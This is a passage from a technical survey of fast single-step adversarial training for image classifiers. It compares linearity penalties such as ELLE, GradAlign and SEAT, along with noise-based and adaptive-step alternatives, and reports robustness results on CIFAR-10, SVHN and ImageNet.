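During an FGSM run, the group also tried more elaborate versions of the error: averaging over two sets of three points, fixing α at 0.5, and searching for the worst α with ten gradient steps. Each differed from the original only by a roughly constant factor, both before and after the collapse. Changing λ can compensate for such a factor, so the group kept the simple version with one random set of points.

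ELLE's values of λ are much larger than GradAlign's 0.2 or 2 because the squared error they multiply is so small, at most a few ten-thousandths in runs at 8/255. With λ = 4,000, an error of 0.0001 adds 0.4 to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, ELLE still collapsed at some radii with λ = 100 or 1,000, while λ = 100,000 prevented the collapse but reduced robustness at small radii. SVHN needed a λ of at least 20,000. The ELLE paper recommends values between 4,000 and 20,000.

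### How much time ELLE saves

On an NVIDIA A100, a 30-epoch CIFAR-10 run took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 minutes with ELLE and 15.89 minutes with GradAlign. ELLE added 24% to FGSM's training time, and GradAlign added 214%.

ELLE's saving over GradAlign is larger than the difference in arithmetic would suggest. ELLE needs weight gradients at four points per image: the FGSM example and the three points used in the penalty. Including the attack, this takes 2L + 4(3L − 1) = 14L − 4 layer operations, about 2.8 times as many as FGSM training and only slightly fewer than GradAlign.

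ELLE's speed advantage probably comes from the fact that its extra points do not depend on each other. A GPU can process them in one larger batch, which takes little extra time if the original batch left part of the GPU idle, whereas the passes of double backpropagation must run one after another. If this explanation is right, ELLE's advantage should shrink on a slower GPU, or with a network large enough to keep the GPU busy. This fits Finlay and Oberman's timings on an older GPU, where computing one input gradient and one additional loss value per image made training take 2.5 times as long.

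The larger batch also takes more memory, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues called the main limitation of their method. ELLE processes three extra points per image, while GradAlign and CURE need only one. These counts somewhat overstate ELLE's disadvantage, because the double backpropagation in GradAlign and CURE stores a second set of values for each point in the penalty. To save memory, the group also tested a version of ELLE that uses the FGSM example as x_b and so needs only two extra points. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1,000 and 5,000, despite the blind spot described earlier.

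### ELLE-A

A constant λ penalizes nonlinearity even when FGSM works well. In the first 15 epochs of a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, the three-point error was about ten times smaller with ELLE than with plain FGSM, although the FGSM network had not yet collapsed. ELLE was therefore making the loss more linear than necessary at that stage.

ELLE-A, the adaptive version, raises λ only when the error is unusually large. It starts with λ = 0 and keeps a list of the errors from all earlier batches. For each new batch, it applies the rule

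$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max} & \text{if } E > \mathrm{mean} + 2\times\text{standard deviation}\\[2pt] \gamma\,\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where E is the new error, and the mean and standard deviation come from the list. The decay rate γ is 0.99. The rule sets λ before the weight update, so a sudden rise in the error affects the update for that same batch. If no further rise follows, λ halves every 69 batches and falls to 2% of its maximum within one CIFAR-10 epoch of 391 batches.

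This speed matters because Pan found that the steep part of a collapse can last less than a quarter of an epoch. A gradual loss of linearity could be harder for the rule to catch, because each new error enters the list and raises the threshold for later ones. λ jumped to its maximum more often at larger radii, where FGSM is more likely to collapse. It jumped less often when the group combined ELLE-A with N-FGSM's noise, which suggests that the noise already keeps the loss more linear.

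### Robustness on CIFAR-10

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the linearity penalties by training ResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs with three random seeds. To avoid LLR's search, they measured its linearization error at a random point, so the LLR results below are for a simplified version. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack (AA).

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AA, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AA, 16/255 |
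|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR (random point) | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

At 8/255, ELLE was about two points less robust than GradAlign, and adapting λ (ELLE-A) recovered most of that difference. PGD-10 training was still 2.6 points ahead of ELLE-A. At 16/255, every penalty was more than six points behind PGD-10.

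At 16/255, ELLE's clean accuracy is much higher than GradAlign's, but this may be because the GradAlign runs were unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points in clean accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own GradAlign runs at this radius were stable, with clean accuracy close to ELLE's and higher accuracy than ELLE under AutoAttack. The comparison therefore supports the claim that ELLE can roughly match GradAlign in much less time, but not that it produces more robust networks.

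In longer training runs of 200 epochs, ELLE didn't collapse at any radius tested, up to 12/255 on SVHN and 26/255 on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM collapsed starting at 8/255 on SVHN and 18/255 on CIFAR-10. The next table gives accuracies under PGD-20 for a wide residual network after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Radius ε | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

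The group also trained ResNet-18 networks for 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255. Robustness repeatedly disappeared and returned within a few epochs with N-FGSM, but only declined gradually with ELLE. This gradual decline is common in long adversarial training and is known as robust overfitting. In later tests, other researchers found ELLE less stable than these results suggest.

### Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM

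ELLE-A can also be used with single-step attacks other than plain FGSM. Abad Rocamora and colleagues added it to N-FGSM, which needs no penalty at moderate radii. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 after the short training schedule.

| Dataset and radius | N-FGSM | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.81% | 45.05% | 46.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 20.59% | 20.48% | 24.77% |
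| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 10.96% | 12.03% | 14.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 26/255 | 1.17% | 4.37% | 6.09% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 46.45% | 46.70% | 53.00% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 21.18% | 26.35% | 32.98% |

The largest gain was 5.2 points, on SVHN at 12/255. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made almost no difference at the two smaller radii, where N-FGSM alone was at least as robust as ELLE or ELLE-A with plain FGSM. At 26/255, it added about a point of robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell from 37.73% to 26.77%.

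The penalty was more useful when N-FGSM was unstable. With a wide residual network at 26/255 on CIFAR-10, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.31% to 12.22%. ELLE-A also prevented collapses in single-step versions of two other training methods. At 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 38.20% for AdvMixUp and from 0.01% to 17.55% for TRADES, which penalizes differences between predictions for clean and adversarial images.

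### ImageNet at 8/255

The ImageNet experiments with GradAlign only went up to a radius of 6/255, where plain FGSM was still stable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 15 epochs at 2/255 and 8/255, and FGSM failed at 8/255. The robust accuracies below were measured with PGD-50-10.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.66% | 42.61% | 48.85% | 5.23 ± 4.15% |
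| N-FGSM | 61.11% | 44.54% | 43.29% | 13.32 ± 1.21% |
| ELLE-A | 62.05% | 41.49% | 42.40% | 12.40 ± 1.78% |
| N-FGSM + ELLE-A | 58.95% | 42.20% | 38.04% | 14.58 ± 1.10% |

ELLE-A more than doubled FGSM's robust accuracy at 8/255, which is good evidence that a linearity penalty based on random points can work on images with many more pixels. But N-FGSM did slightly better without a penalty. Combining the two gave the highest robust accuracy, though its 1.3-point lead over N-FGSM is about equal to the standard deviations. Its clean accuracy was also five points lower. At 2/255, where FGSM was stable, adding ELLE-A reduced clean and robust accuracy by one to two points.

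### SEAT's linearization penalty

SEAT (Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training), the method that *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* proposed in 2022, penalizes the linearization error at the adversarial example:

$$\lambda\,\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|, \qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The attack starts at a random point in the cube and takes one sign step. It maximizes the linearization error plus the margin by which the best wrong class outscores the correct one, rather than the cross-entropy loss. This favors perturbations that both fool the network and reveal nonlinearity. The weight update then lowers the sum of the same error and the cross-entropy loss at the resulting example. Flooding, an optional addition, replaces the training loss ℓ with |ℓ − b| + b, which cannot fall below a chosen level b.

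The penalty contains the gradient ∇ℓ(x), so minimizing it exactly would require double backpropagation. The paper does not specify whether training differentiates this gradient or treats it as a constant. The reported times suggest it is treated as a constant, since an epoch took 1.5 minutes with SEAT, compared with 1.3 with FGSM and 3.3 with GradAlign.

If the gradient is a constant, the penalty has a simple effect. When the loss at the adversarial example is lower than predicted, as it tends to be after a collapse, the terms combine into

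$$\tfrac12\,\ell(x+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\ell(x)+\text{constant}$$

and training puts equal weight on the clean and adversarial images. When the loss is higher than predicted, the weights become 1.5 for the adversarial image and −0.5 for the clean one. The penalty then makes training less eager to lower the loss at the adversarial example once that loss is already suspiciously low. It does not directly change the gradient at the clean image to improve the prediction.

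In an ablation at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the full method with flooding reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 42.2% without the linearization penalty, to 44.3% without flooding, and to 44.3% without the modified attack. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy the most, but the network didn't collapse without it. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty improves robustness at 8/255, but not that it prevents catastrophic overfitting there.

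Much of SEAT's claimed saving over multi-step training comes from training for fewer epochs. The journal version, *Revisiting single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), repeats the claim that SEAT matches a ten-step method with 3% of the computation. That figure is explained by the conference paper's timings, in which SEAT trained for 30 epochs at 1.5 minutes each and TRADES for 100 epochs at 13.2 minutes each. Per epoch, SEAT took 11% as long as TRADES and 28% as long as seven-step PGD training.

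### Penalizing changes in the outputs

Two other methods avoid double backpropagation by comparing the network's outputs at two points. Sriramanan and colleagues proposed both of them, GAT in 2020 and NuAT in 2021. In the formulation that Abad Rocamora and colleagues give, GAT penalizes

$$\|f(x)-f(x+\eta)\|_2^2$$

where f gives the network's outputs and η is a random corner of the cube. NuAT puts the output differences for a whole batch into a matrix, with one row per image, and penalizes its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

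Both penalties are zero only if the outputs at the two points are identical, so they push the network towards a locally constant function, which is a stricter condition than local linearity. If f is linear around x with slope matrix J, the outputs differ by Jη, and GAT's penalty, averaged over random corners, is ε² times the sum of the squared entries of J. GAT therefore penalizes steepness even when there is no curvature, and FGSM training already discourages steepness along the attack direction. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* suggests that constraining all outputs this strongly may explain why GAT loses more accuracy than other methods. In its comparison at 8/255, GAT had 75.9% clean accuracy and 39.0% under AutoAttack, while GradAlign had 79.5% and 44.1%.

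Comparing only two points can also miss a bend between them, because the outputs at x and x+η can be almost the same while the outputs halfway between are very different. Collapsed networks show this kind of pattern along the FGSM direction. ELLE uses a third point between the other two, so ELLE's error can reflect such a bend.

GAT collapses at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 0.54% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with GAT, although its clean accuracy was 78.52%. Adding ELLE-A raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 13.83%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, but lowered clean accuracy to 65.71%. N-FGSM reached 20.59% under AutoAttack without any penalty. A wide residual network improved more with ELLE-A, from 0.95% to 17.30%, but needed λ = 50,000, five times the value for the ResNet-18. At 26/255, GAT with ELLE-A reached less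 than 7% with either network, below the 10% a classifier would get by assigning every image to the same class.

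## When do these regularizers fail?

A linearity penalty can fail if its weight λ is too small or too large. If λ is too small, catastrophic overfitting returns. If λ is too large, the penalty dominates training and the network gives almost the same output for every image. Accuracy under a strong attack usually shows which failure has occurred. It is close to 0% after catastrophic overfitting, whereas a network with constant output scores 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and up to about 18.5% on SVHN.

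### Choosing λ

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a range of λ values for GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with three seeds each. Accuracy under PGD-50-10 was highest at λ = 2 and stayed at 26% or more between 0.25 and 4. With smaller values, some or all runs collapsed, and with larger values accuracy fell slowly. They concluded that the exact choice of λ matters little. No GradAlign run collapsed in their main experiments, where they tuned λ only at 8/255 and 16/255 and interpolated on a logarithmic scale for the other radii.

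At 26/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a much narrower range of usable λ values. Of the seven they tried, doubling from 0.25 to 16, only λ = 1 gave a network that neither collapsed nor became constant. That network reached 15.90% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 17.80% for ELLE. Extending the logarithmic rule to this radius would give a λ of about 36, which is far too large. De Jorge and colleagues had also found GradAlign hard to tune at large radii.

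The learning rate may also matter. GradAlign with λ = 2 worked in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at 24/255 and 32/255 but failed at 26/255 in the later study by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had lowered the maximum learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1 for those runs, while the later study used 0.2. Neither group varied the learning rate on its own, so its effect remains uncertain.

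The range probably narrows because a robust network has little advantage over a constant one at large radii. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30 under any attack. At 26/255, even PGD-10 training reached only 14.42% under AutoAttack, so the adversarial loss of a useful network can't be far below 2.30. Moving away from a constant network therefore lowers the cross-entropy loss only slightly. A collapse, however, lowers the FGSM loss by more than it would at small radii, because that loss is higher to begin with.

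ELLE and the random-point version of LLR are also sensitive to setting λ too low or too high. On SVHN, ELLE collapsed with λ = 10,000 and ELLE-A with λ = 5,000, both within ELLE's recommended range of 4,000 to 20,000. Some settings call for values above that range, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 100,000 for N-FGSM with ELLE-A on ImageNet at 16/255.

### Networks that become constant

The constant networks mentioned earlier came from three GradAlign runs that Abad Rocamora and colleagues did at 26/255 with λ = 8. In these networks, misalignment rose to 1 while the three-point error went to 0.

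GradAlign's training loss is therefore very high in this state, at about 10.3 (8 from the penalty and about 2.30 from the cross-entropy). A constant network is far from the best solution, so training must have become stuck there. One possible reason is the factor 1/‖g′‖ in the penalty's derivative. When the gradients are tiny, this factor makes the updates large, and their direction may change from batch to batch. Such updates could outweigh the small cross-entropy gradient, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

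A rise in misalignment can mean either that the loss has become strongly curved or that the network has become flat. Clean accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because it tends to rise in a collapse and falls to chance level in a constant network. ELLE's penalty, by contrast, is zero for a constant network, so a very large λ directly favors flattening, and the three-point error does not reveal it.

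On SVHN, networks can become constant, giving the same output for every input, even without a penalty. To prevent this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion gradually increased the attack radius over the first 5 of 15 epochs for every method. All five networks they trained at a radius of 12/255 with "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, still became constant.

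### GradAlign at larger radii

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared GradAlign with ELLE across many radii, using each method's recommended settings. On CIFAR-100, GradAlign failed in both ways. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds.

| Radius ε | GradAlign | ELLE | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 27.61 ± 0.29% | 26.43 ± 0.27% | 27.84 ± 0.62% |
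| 8/255 | 13.67 ± 9.69% | 20.01 ± 0.11% | 22.05 ± 0.60% |
| 10/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 15.88 ± 0.21% | 17.72 ± 0.64% |
| 12/255 | 13.23 ± 0.40% | 13.01 ± 0.15% | 14.70 ± 0.41% |
| 16/255 | 3.72 ± 3.84% | 8.94 ± 0.12% | 10.86 ± 0.10% |
| 18/255 | 1.00 ± 0.00% | 7.63 ± 0.07% | 9.49 ± 0.17% |

On CIFAR-100, GradAlign collapsed in every run at 10/255 but worked at 12/255, so the radius alone can't explain the failures. The choice of λ might explain them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not tested CIFAR-100, and their λ values for CIFAR-10 rise with the radius, from 0.20 at 8/255 to 0.36 at 10/255, 0.63 at 12/255 and 2 at 16/255. If the later study used these values, λ may have been too small at 8/255 and 10/255, suitable at 12/255, and too large from 16/255 on.

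On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign averaged 27.92 ± 19.63% under AutoAttack. Three runs would have almost exactly this mean and population standard deviation if two reached 41.8% and one fell to zero. So one seed probably collapsed, while the other two were as robust as ELLE, which averaged 41.77%.

GradAlign was stable in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's five runs at the same radius. They used λ = 2.5 and a maximum learning rate of 0.05, and increased the radius gradually. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give a maximum learning rate of 0.2 and don't mention increasing the radius gradually. Either difference could have made their training less stable.

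Multi-step training can also fail at large radii. On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 training averaged 13.55 ± 7.11% accuracy under AutoAttack at 20/255, lower than its 16.26% at the larger radius of 22/255. The same calculation suggests that one run fell to about 3.5% while the others reached about 18.6%.

Avoiding a collapse at the largest radii gains little. ELLE reached 11.71% on CIFAR-10 at 26/255, barely more than a network that always predicts the same class. It is also unclear whether a classifier should resist perturbations this large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that changes of 24/255 or more can alter what a person sees in low-contrast images, but they found no clear change in the randomly chosen images they inspected.

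### GradAlign in longer runs

A method that works for 30 epochs may still collapse later. In 200-epoch runs at radius 18/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM collapsed around epoch 30 with one learning-rate schedule and around epoch 150 with another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call this delayed catastrophic overfitting. They also use the term when a method works at one radius but collapses at a larger one.

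The evidence on GradAlign conflicts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with GradAlign's default λ and got erratic results, with collapses at several radii, including 8/255, 16/255 and 18/255, and final accuracy at chance level at 24/255 and 26/255.

The 2020 runs used a cyclic learning rate and batches of 128 images, while the 2024 runs used a cosine schedule and batches of 256. In the 2024 study, the training curves for GradAlign at 18/255 show no collapse, but the average over three runs at that radius indicates one. Probably only some of the seeds collapsed.

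The choice of λ also favoured ELLE in at least some of the long runs. For their main 200-epoch schedule, Abad Rocamora and colleagues set ELLE's λ to 10,000 on CIFAR-10, the largest value that had performed well in short runs, to make sure it didn't collapse. They made no similar adjustment for GradAlign in the cosine runs, where it failed. These results show that GradAlign's default λ isn't reliable in long training, but they don't show that a larger λ would also fail.

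### ELLE's unstable result in 2026

ELLE was less stable than GradAlign in the 2026 FastAT Benchmark. The standard deviation of its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 25 points, compared with 0.62 points for GradAlign. Pan and Yao took ELLE's variation as a sign of catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random initialization.

We can roughly reconstruct the three ELLE runs from the published means and standard deviations if we assume that two runs had equal accuracy on each test and the third differed. The mean and standard deviation then determine both values, except for whether the third run was higher or lower. For the table, we assume that it had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as a collapsed network would.

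| Test | Reported | Two runs (inferred) | Third run (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.78 ± 8.82% | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.0% | 3.3% |

The calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs. The population standard deviation would make the third run's accuracy under AutoAttack negative.

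The inferred values for the two matching runs look like those of an ordinary robust network. Their accuracy hardly changes between 10 and 50 PGD steps and is about five points lower under AutoAttack, much like GradAlign's. In the third run, accuracy falls by about five points each time the attack gets more steps, and AutoAttack then reduces it to almost zero. Gradient masking would be expected to produce this pattern, but it is inferred, and the individual runs could have differed in other ways.

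The masked network may have been selected because of how the benchmark's checkpoints were chosen. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, which is normally one from before a collapse. But a masked network can do well against a ten-step attack. Plain FGSM training reached only 42.99% under PGD-10 at its selected checkpoints, so if the ELLE run collapsed early, the masked network's apparent 46.7% could have been higher than the accuracy of every robust checkpoint from that run.

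For the same reason, GradAlign's small standard deviation doesn't rule out that some of its runs collapsed. Plain FGSM's standard deviation under AutoAttack was even smaller, at 0.30 points, because early checkpoints can give consistent results even if every run collapses later.

The benchmark paper doesn't state which λ it used for ELLE and leaves such settings to the configuration files in its public code. The published result therefore doesn't establish whether ELLE fails at a recommended λ. The benchmark also uses label smoothing with a factor of 0.4, which lowers the target probability for the correct class on CIFAR-10 from 1 to 0.64. This discourages confident predictions and probably makes the loss vary less within the cube. ELLE's squared error would then be smaller, so the same λ would have a weaker effect than without smoothing.

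ELLE was more stable on the benchmark's other datasets, with a standard deviation under AutoAttack of 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.21 on Tiny-ImageNet. By contrast, NuAT, which penalizes changes in the network's outputs, was the second most robust method on CIFAR-10, with 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, but did poorly on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy there fell from 25.37% under PGD-10 to 14.41% under AutoAttack.

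### Comparisons with unsuitable λ

Teymourian and colleagues compared their adaptive-step method, SORA, with ELLE and GradAlign. For all datasets and networks, they set λ to 1,000 for ELLE and 0.2 for GradAlign, which they described as the original recommendations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But 1,000 is only a quarter of the smallest λ in ELLE's recommended range, and ELLE had collapsed at some radii on CIFAR-10 with that value. GradAlign's 0.2 is the original value for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the radius used in most of these tests, but GradAlign had needed a λ of 2.5 on SVHN.

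They were concerned that a larger λ for ELLE might cause numerical overflow in the weights. ELLE's squared error has no upper limit, whereas GradAlign's penalty can't exceed 2λ. With λ = 10,000, a squared error of 0.1 would add 1,000 to ELLE's training loss. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained successfully with values of 10,000 and more, so values this large don't always cause overflow.

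Teymourian and colleagues used one setting throughout because a fast method loses much of its advantage if every new dataset requires a search for λ. Trying seven values with full-length runs, as in the GradAlign test at 26/255, takes seven times the computation of a single run. The researchers also searched for better settings for some competing methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, but found either none that worked well there or only ones that substantially reduced performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

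This fairly tests how well a method works without tuning, but it doesn't show what the method's penalty can achieve with a suitable λ. Even so, Teymourian and colleagues listed ELLE among the methods that stayed robust on the medical datasets, though it needed more computation or memory. The low λ may have reduced ELLE's accuracy, but it didn't cause a general collapse.

### Robust overfitting

Linearity penalties don't prevent robust overfitting, the slow decline in test robustness during long training. They address catastrophic overfitting, in which the training attack stops finding damaging perturbations and the network loses its robustness on training and test images alike. In robust overfitting, the attack still works and the network remains robust on the training images, so making the loss more linear doesn't address the cause.

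Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs had slightly lower robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy, with no sudden drop. In the 200-epoch runs with a cosine schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy also declined gradually at radii between 8/255 and 16/255, and collapsed only at larger radii.

Adapting λ can make the decline worse. ELLE-A was more robust than ELLE in the short runs at 8/255, but it ended the 200-epoch experiments with lower PGD-20 accuracy, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attributed to robust overfitting. ELLE-A's penalty is weak for much of training, which may make it easier for the network to fit details of the training images that don't generalize. Early stopping should work better against this decline than against catastrophic overfitting, because the decline is gradual and the network can finish most of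 its learning first.

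## Is a penalty on nonlinearity necessary?

A penalty on nonlinearity isn't necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Multi-step training prevents it without one, as do several single-step methods. It is less clear whether these methods keep the loss nearly linear by other means, or whether a network can stay robust in single-step training even when its loss is strongly curved.

### What would show that linearity matters?

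The easiest claim to support is that nonlinearity accompanies the failure, because this only requires tracking both in the same training run, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did in 2020. But other properties of the network change at the same time. For example, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. We can't tell from timing alone which of these changes causes the others.

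A stronger claim is that keeping the loss linear is sufficient to prevent the failure. If linearity means a small worst-case linearization error γ, this follows from the earlier result that the loss at the FGSM example is within 2γ of the maximum. Suppose a collapsed network classifies an FGSM example correctly with a loss of 0.1 but misclassifies another point in the cube. The correct class has a probability of at most one half at that point, so the loss there is at least 0.69. FGSM then falls short of the maximum loss by at least 0.59, so γ must be at least about 0.3. A network with a much smaller γ can't fail in this way.

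A penalty can still fail if it doesn't make the loss linear enough. On the medical dataset PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried GradAlign with five values of λ from 0.2 to 1, and accuracy under PGD-10 never exceeded 8.65%. With ELLE, it was at least 38.8% for every λ they tried between 1,000 and 20,000. GradAlign's failure would show that aligned gradients aren't enough only if the gradients stayed aligned in those runs, but they reported only accuracies for the sweep. All five values were also below the λ of 2.5 that GradAlign had needed on SVHN.

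A single network that stays robust after its loss has become strongly nonlinear would refute the claim that linearity is necessary. Showing that a method works without a penalty is not enough, because the method may keep the loss linear anyway.

### A small network that recovered

Sivashankar and Selvam reported such a counterexample in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*. Their network had two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 62,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at 16/255 and measured robustness with PGD-10 on 1,000 test images.

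Of the four runs described earlier, two used an orthogonality penalty on the weight matrices W of the fully connected layers:

$$\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

This penalty is zero if the columns of W are orthogonal and have length 1. Such a matrix cannot lengthen a vector, so the layer cannot amplify a small change in its input.

In the two runs without GradAlign, robustness kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably, and it recovered after the collapse while alignment was almost zero. Robustness fell and recovered between epochs 20 and 60 in the plain FGSM run, and between epochs 10 and 30 in the run with the orthogonality penalty. With GradAlign, robustness never declined. Sivashankar and Selvam concluded that high linearity is probably sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary.

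GradAlign also made the weights more orthogonal than plain FGSM training did. In this network, orthogonal weights therefore look more like a result of local linearity than a way to achieve it.

The evidence against necessity is weak. The study reports its results only as curves, without the number of seeds. PGD-10 also relies on gradients, which are least reliable when alignment is near zero, so the recovery could be gradient masking. The gradients may also have been tiny, in which case alignment can be close to zero even if the loss is almost flat. Testing the recovered network with AutoAttack and measuring its linearization error would distinguish between these explanations.

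### Noise instead of a penalty

N-FGSM and NoiseAug both avoid the collapse at moderate radii by adding noise. Neither shows that linearity is unnecessary, because the earlier results for both suggest that noise makes the loss more linear.

Noise without a penalty isn't always enough to keep single-step training robust. In long CIFAR-10 runs, N-FGSM collapsed at perturbation sizes of 18/255 and above, while ELLE, which penalizes nonlinearity, remained stable. Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM reached only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST at 8/255.

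In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a class. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain such patterns, so the collapsed network can recognize the class from the perturbation itself. On this view, nonlinearity would be a symptom, because the network has to respond differently to the full perturbation than to a smaller one.

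To test the idea, they added a term to FGSM-RS training that depends on the distance between each perturbation and a running average for its class. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the network finished with 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% without the term. They also report stable training with a penalty on weights that are far from their layer's mean. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped only briefly before it collapsed again.

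### Changing the shape of the attack

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, avoid both penalties and noise. Their method, lᵖ-FGSM, replaces the limit on each pixel with a limit on the lᵖ norm of the whole perturbation, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation under this limit is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

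As p goes to infinity, this becomes the FGSM perturbation. With p = 2, it points along the gradient. For values in between, pixels with smaller gradient components move less. If one component is a thousand times smaller than another, its pixel moves 80% as far at p = 32 and 10% as far at p = 4.

The method lowers p when a few pixels dominate the gradient. It measures this concentration with the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector, ‖g‖₁/(√d ‖g‖₂), where d is the number of pixel values. The cosine is 1 if all components have the same size. If 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 components are equal and the rest are zero, it is 0.18. Mehouachi and Jabari saw this concentration increase sharply at the start of a collapse, and they consider it the key mechanism.

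Concentration can't replace nonlinearity as an explanation, because FGSM is exact on a linear loss however concentrated the gradient is. Concentration does harm because a little curvature can change the sign of a small gradient component, and FGSM still moves that pixel by the full ε. This happened to pixel 2 in the two-pixel example, where the step with p = 2 reaches a loss of 1.25 and FGSM's longer step reaches only 1.20.

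Under the FastAT Benchmark's protocol, lᵖ-FGSM reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took 1.02 times as long to train as FGSM. Plain FGSM reached 37.28% and GradAlign 47.99%. None of the three lᵖ-FGSM runs collapsed, but on CIFAR-100 training with the same setting collapsed late, after the checkpoint chosen for testing. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a stronger setting for that dataset, so their method needs some tuning too.

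A shorter step may explain part of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it. If the gradient's components behave like normal random variables, the setting used on CIFAR-10 gives a p of about 37. The root-mean-square change per pixel is then at most 0.81ε, or 6.4/255 when ε is 8/255. Plain FGSM training was stable at 6/255 in de Jorge and colleagues' 30-epoch runs. But in experiments on a wide residual network, fixed values of p from 32 upwards only delayed the collapse, although p = 32 shortens the step at least as much.

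Mehouachi and Jabari tracked concentration, not gradient alignment, so their experiments don't show whether the loss stayed linear. Their plots of the loss around training images suggest that it became roughly convex within ten epochs. A convex loss is highest at a corner of the cube, but FGSM may step to a different corner.

### SORA adapts the step to the curvature

SORA, the adaptive method of Teymourian and colleagues, measures nonlinearity without penalizing it. It uses the same two gradients as PertAlign, g, which is used for the attack, and g′, which is taken at the resulting adversarial example, so it also adds almost no computation.

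To choose a step size, SORA treats the loss as quadratic along the attack direction s = sign(g):

$$\ell(x+\alpha s)\approx \ell(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,s^\top H s$$

The initial slope is ‖g‖₁, and the slope after a step of size α is sᵀg′. Their ratio, v = sᵀg′/‖g‖₁, shows how much the slope has changed. A quadratic loss reaches its peak where the slope is zero, which gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-v}$$

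For example, if the slope has halved after a step of α, then v = 0.5 and the peak is at 2α. If the slope hasn't fallen at all, SORA uses its largest allowed step.

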